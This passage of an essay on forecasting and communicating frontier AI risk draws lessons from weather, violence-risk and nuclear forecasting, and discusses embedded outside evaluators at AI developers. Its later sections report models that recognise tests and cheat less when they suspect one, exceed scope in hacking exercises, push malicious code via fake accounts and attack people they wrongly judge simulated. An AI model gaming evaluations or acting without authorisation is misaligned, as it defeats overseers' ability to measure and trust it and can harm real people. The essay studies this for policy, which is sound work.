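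Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that numerical estimates are a poor way to communicate AI risk. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

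Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since anyone can track who was right about AI. She also saw them as an addition to scenarios and verbal descriptions, not a replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They favour forecasting benchmark results and economic effects, provided the question is precise, and they don't mind if companies use extinction estimates privately. They want forecasters to publish their reasoning so that officials can judge it. Hickman's accountability argument is convincing for questions that are resolved within a few years. It doesn't cover extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that short-range accuracy was unrelated to views on long-run risk makes it harder to extend the argument that far.

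A better reply is that a government without a number still has to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction, and they have no reference class for that either. One reader made this objection in the comments on their essay. Their defence is that whoever wants to take away a freedom bears the burden of proof. But people who never agreed to a risk can also ask the company creating it for a justification. A panel's estimate of 0.38% is far too weak a reason to interfere for someone who starts from the freedom to build, but someone who starts from the right not to be endangered will want the builder to show that the panel is wrong.

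### How far the objection reaches

The objections to extinction estimates apply much less to estimates of ransomware damage. There are thousands of past attacks, even if companies record them badly. The formula is a crude theory, but people can dispute each part of it. Every year produces a new total. An official who based a rule on these figures could show a company the calculation and invite it to correct the 60% or the ten gangs. Figures from an AI model playing an expert would be harder to defend, and eight of the nine scenarios rest on them. Murray and colleagues admit that the method also can't cover completely new kinds of attack, because these have no baseline.

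A large human-caused epidemic falls between the two. The lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but not a tight one. If the true chance of such an epidemic were 1.5% a year, there would still be an 86% chance of going ten years without one. At 0.3% a year, that chance would be 97%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore hardly help in choosing between the two estimates.

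An official may not need to choose between these estimates, however. An epidemic on this scale kills at least 100,000 people, so a yearly chance of 0.3% means at least 300 deaths a year on average, and 1.5% means at least 1,500. Checking orders for synthetic DNA could be worth its cost at either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which are useful over a wide range of estimates. The epidemic study also estimates the risk both with and without precautions, and an official needs that difference to judge what a precaution is worth. A single probability of extinction doesn't provide it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that it isn't clear what such a number assumes about precautions, since AI companies work on controlling their models as part of making a product people will buy.

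A policy decision about extinction risk can depend almost entirely on the probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, which would justify halting AI development if a halt worked. A chance of 1 in a million means 8,000 deaths, which might justify a research budget. An official can't determine from the tournament's estimates which probability is right, and the estimates are weakest where a policy would have to depend on them. They do show that the participants, who had studied the question for months and included a group chosen for forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI, mostly did not put the risk near zero.

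In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five fields, including aviation, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. Engineers can guarantee a design by reasoning from how its parts work, but AI developers don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to do that.

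## Which conditions of weather forecasting hold for AI

*Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, lists five conditions that might explain why weather forecasters judge their own forecasts so accurately (in the chapter *Understanding Hazards and Risks*). Forecasters make many forecasts of the same kind. They have long statistics on how often the event happens. A computer gives them a prediction before they make their own. They soon learn whether the event occurred, and nobody can dispute the answer. Their profession admits that it is imprecise and needs training.

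The committee thought that people who assess other risks lacked most of these conditions and were overconfident as a result. It gave the example of dams. About 1 in 300 fails the first time its reservoir fills, but civil engineers did not normally estimate the chance that a finished dam would fail, even though they had this base rate.

### Frontier models and the five conditions

**Practice.** The Philadelphia office issued 7,310 rain probabilities in two years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute studied just over 30 frontier systems in the same length of time. At that rate, an evaluator who gave each system one overall risk rating would need more than four centuries to make as many forecasts. But testing a single system involves hundreds of tasks and runs, so evaluators could get plenty of practice at predicting their results.

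**Base rates.** Developers have begun to count small incidents, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. The 1989 chapter warns that a record without disasters may mean that the technology is harmless, that it is dangerous and people have been lucky, or that the chance of disaster is very low.

**Statistical support.** Model Output Statistics depended on an archive of past predictions and outcomes. AI developers have test scores but no matching record of harm, and they replace their models every few months. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not an estimate of risk. SaferAI's cyberattack estimates relied on expert opinion to connect scores to damage because there were no past cases to fit.

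**Feedback.** A forecaster at Philadelphia's airport knew within hours whether it had rained, but questions about AI risk can stay unsettled for months. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It still couldn't tell whether they had almost four months later, despite seeing a great deal of unpublished data. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explained that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

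Anthropic admitted its imprecision when it raised its August rating because of uncertainty. Training its assessors in calibration would cost little, and feedback helped participants in Benson and Önkal's experiment. But such training needs events with known outcomes, so assessors would have to practice on predictions about smaller events.

Evaluators could meet most of the conditions for the smaller events, but they can't get feedback or a base rate for a catastrophe. The other conditions are of limited use without those two.

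### Violence forecasts modelled on the weather

In 1996 the psychologist John Monahan and the sociologist Henry Steadman applied the committee's five conditions to mental health law. Clinicians often have to tell a court or a hospital whether a patient may become violent, and Monahan and Steadman thought meteorology could offer lessons in how to word it. They noted that the National Weather Service gave percentages for ordinary rain but issued "watches" and "warnings" for tornadoes and hurricanes, partly because it doubted that the public could make good use of very small probabilities. They suggested similar categories for violence, from low to very high, each paired with an action. At "moderate" a clinician would gather more information, and at "very high" the clinician would act at once, for instance by admitting the patient to hospital or warning a possible victim.

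Clinicians adopted categories much more readily than numbers. In a survey by Kirk Heilbrun and his colleagues around 2000, American psychologists most valued statements that named a patient's risk factors and the treatment that might reduce them. The HCR-20, a checklist that clinicians use in many countries, ends with a rating of low, moderate or high rather than a probability.

American courts accept statistical tools, but judges often see the result as a label. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants from 1 to 10 and groups the scores as low, medium or high. The court ruled that a score must not decide a sentence, and required a written warning that the scores describe groups and can't identify which individuals will reoffend. The reference-class problem arises here too, but the defendant can object.

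Monahan, Steadman and colleagues also built a program that produced real probabilities, using records of about 1,000 patients they had followed after discharge. In a test on new patients, reported in 2005, the program predicted violence from 1% of its low-risk group and 64% of its high-risk group. The actual figures were 9% and 35%, or 9% and 49% under a slightly broader definition of violence. The program separated the two groups, so it had some resolution, but its probabilities were too extreme. The researchers found this out only because they had followed the new patients too.

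AI developers' capability thresholds resemble the categories that clinicians adopted, since each comes with a prescribed action. Tornado warnings also come with a prescribed action, but the Weather Service can count how many of its warnings were followed by a tornado. Without such a count, people know what to do but cannot learn whether the advice is good.

### What reactor regulators kept

Nuclear regulators had no record of disasters to work from either. At first they argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such an accident was very improbable, which required them to estimate its probability.

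The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, estimated how often a nuclear reactor's core would melt. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated the chance of each failure, such as a pump not starting or an operator making a mistake, and combined them. They arrived at about one core melt in 20,000 years of running a reactor. One adviser had asked beforehand whether anyone should attempt the study before knowing how to do it.

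Critics attacked the figures in WASH-1400, and a review group concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected the study and stopped treating its estimate of the total risk as reliable. On 28 March a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. One accident can't prove the analysis right, but the study's breakdown of the risk by cause had highlighted the kinds of failure that occurred, even though the commission no longer trusted its total.

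The Commission returned to using numbers in 1986, when it adopted safety goals. One goal is that a reactor should raise a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident by no more than a thousandth. The working limit for damage to the core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that allows about one such accident a century, and by the 3/*n* rule it would take 300 accident-free years to confirm that they met the limit. Because that is too long to wait, regulators instead check the parts, such as how often pumps fail to start, and rate near misses by how close each came to damaging a core.

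This experience supports SaferAI on one point in its argument with Fabien Roger, because the steps were useful even when nobody trusted the total. But engineers can collect failure rates for reactors because those of the same design run for decades with the same pumps, whereas an AI model may be out of date before anyone has collected its failure rates.

### When the forecaster owns the hazard

Unlike a weather service, which doesn't make the rain it forecasts, an AI developer may lose customers or face new rules if it gives its own model a high risk rating. Commercial interests affect weather forecasts too, as when The Weather Channel avoided saying 50%, but Bickel and Kim could check the company's numbers against public rain records. Outsiders can't check a developer's risk ratings as easily, because most of the evidence about a frontier model is on the developer's computers.

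Developers have responded by giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as colleagues. METR had wanted Anthropic to replace the veto it held over earlier reviews with a right to redact. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

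In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An official can learn what METR concluded, and that METR thinks it saw good grounds, but can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusions.

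OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms also cover conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes.

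Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

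NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short. Apollo used its right to complain within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) added that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, an official should not take Apollo's silence on a danger as reassurance.

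Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR has an agreement with the company it examines. Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter division of labour, in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. Jordan's commission recommended much the same separation for earthquakes after L'Aquila.

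### Forecasts that change the outcome

A weather forecast does not affect whether it rains, but a published AI risk rating can change the risk. An alarming rating may lead a developer to delay a model or add safeguards, and if the harm then fails to appear, the rating will look like a false alarm. A reassuring rating may lead customers to supervise a model less closely, which makes the rating less accurate than when the company published it.

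Changing a test's conditions can also make a forecast impossible to check. The UK AI Security Institute was right to stop leaving internet access on by default after Claude Mythos 5's hacking exercise. But Mythos 5 went out of scope at a rate of 21%, and nobody will now learn whether forecasting the same rate for the next model would have been accurate under the old conditions.

Flood forecasters partly solve this problem by forecasting the height of the river, which sandbags in the town hardly affect, and leaving others to estimate the damage. AI forecasters could likewise predict how a model will behave in a fixed test. Where they must forecast harm, they can give one probability with a named set of safeguards and another without it, as the biosecurity specialists did for epidemics. Only one of the two can be checked against what happens, but people can see which safeguards the forecast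 assumed.

### Tests that models recognise

Measuring rainfall does not change it, but frontier models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

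A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise, so the 96% doesn't measure how misleading the tests are. Anthropic came closer to measuring this by using tools that read a model's internal states. It found that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

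In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a test designed to tempt them. When the run began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards) fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial test, and peralice calls it very tentative.

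If the effect is real and general, it undermines the usual arithmetic for rare events. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 test runs, which normally shows that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. If misbehaviour is five times as common when nothing reveals the test, as in peralice's experiment, the upper limit for ordinary use is about 5%. If nobody has measured the difference, the test runs don't set an upper limit for ordinary use.

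Better test results can also be hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reruns of the hacking exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being in a test. A forecaster should expect the improvement to carry over into ordinary use if the cause was better training, but not if it was test awareness.

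Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A bad result should therefore raise an estimate of risk by more than a good result lowers it.

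### Quantities that recur

Some AI quantities recur often enough for people to forecast them and score the forecasts. Each is useful only if the people measuring it keep certain things the same.

| Quantity | A published figure | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a search of a developer's records | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | The kinds of transcript and the search method |
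| Runs of a test with unauthorised actions | 9 of 43 | The task, the model's tools and the safeguards |
| Time testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules | From minutes to several hours between model generations | The testers' skill and budget |
| Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% | The scoring method |

A better search can raise the count of AI incidents without any change in the models, just as extra rain gauges would catch more showers. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. For the wider search, the company filtered the records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the filter selected. Because searches can miss cases, UK AISI presents its counts of detected cheating in tests as lower bounds.

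The jailbreak times are promising because they reflect real improvements. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the change as roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system the institute tested could still be jailbroken.

Test results for the next model are the most convenient thing to forecast, because new models arrive every few months. Before testing begins, the developer's staff and an outside evaluator could each write down their forecasts, such as the chance that the model will take unauthorised actions in more than five of 100 runs. A group that answered ten questions on each of about 15 systems a year would make about 150 forecasts. Results for one model tend to move together, as rain does at neighbouring gauges, so these would provide less evidence than 150 independent forecasts. They could still expose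 gross overconfidence. If 30 independent forecasts of 10% were well calibrated, about three of the events would be expected to happen, and nine or more would happen only about one time in 500.

### Rewriting a "low" rating

A developer that now reports its risk as "low" could publish the statement below instead. **Every number and date in it is illustrative**, not an estimate of any real company's risk.

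| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One of the company's models acts without authorisation and causes at least $10 billion of damage, as judged by a named outside panel |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Conditions | The models and safeguards in use on 1 January 2027; without the current monitoring, the average estimate would be 60 in 10,000 |
| Range | Between 1 in 10,000 and 100 in 10,000, with an average of 20 in 10,000 |
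| Basis | Separate estimates by 12 assessors, five of them from outside the company, who all saw the same test results and incident records |
| Confidence | Low; one more serious incident would probably raise the average to about 50 in 10,000 |
| Action threshold | At an average of 10 in 10,000 or more, the regulator requires a second, independent monitoring team |
| Scoring date | 31 January 2028 |

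The threshold comes from the cost-loss rule. Suppose the second team costs $5 million a year and would prevent half the harm. The team is worth paying for when the chance of the event is above 10 in 10,000, which is $5 million divided by the $5 billion of harm it would prevent. The average estimate is twice that, so the regulator should require the team, although many people would call a risk of 20 in 10,000 "low". The regulator, not the company, chooses the threshold, and another regulator with a cheaper precaution could use the same estimate and set a lower threshold.

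Both ends of the range have the same denominator so that they are easy to compare. Stating the confidence separately avoids the ambiguity of Anthropic's August rating.

On the scoring date the panel will almost certainly report that the event didn't happen. That would be true in 998 years out of 1,000 if the average estimate were right, and in 990 if the real chance were five times as high, so one quiet year says almost nothing about which is closer. The company would therefore publish a few forecasts of commoner events beside the main one. These numbers are illustrative too:

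- a 70% chance that a fixed search of 100 million transcripts from 2027 will find between one and five serious incidents;
- a 15% chance that the company's next model will take unauthorised actions in more than five of 100 runs of a fixed test;
- a 40% chance that a fixed team of testers will need more than ten hours to find a universal jailbreak in it.

Each of these would have an answer by January 2028, and the company could add a new set with every model. If events that the assessors called 15% likely kept happening half the time, a regulator would have good reason to distrust their estimate of 20 in 10,000 too. A good record on the small forecasts would be weaker evidence for the main one than a bad record would be against it.
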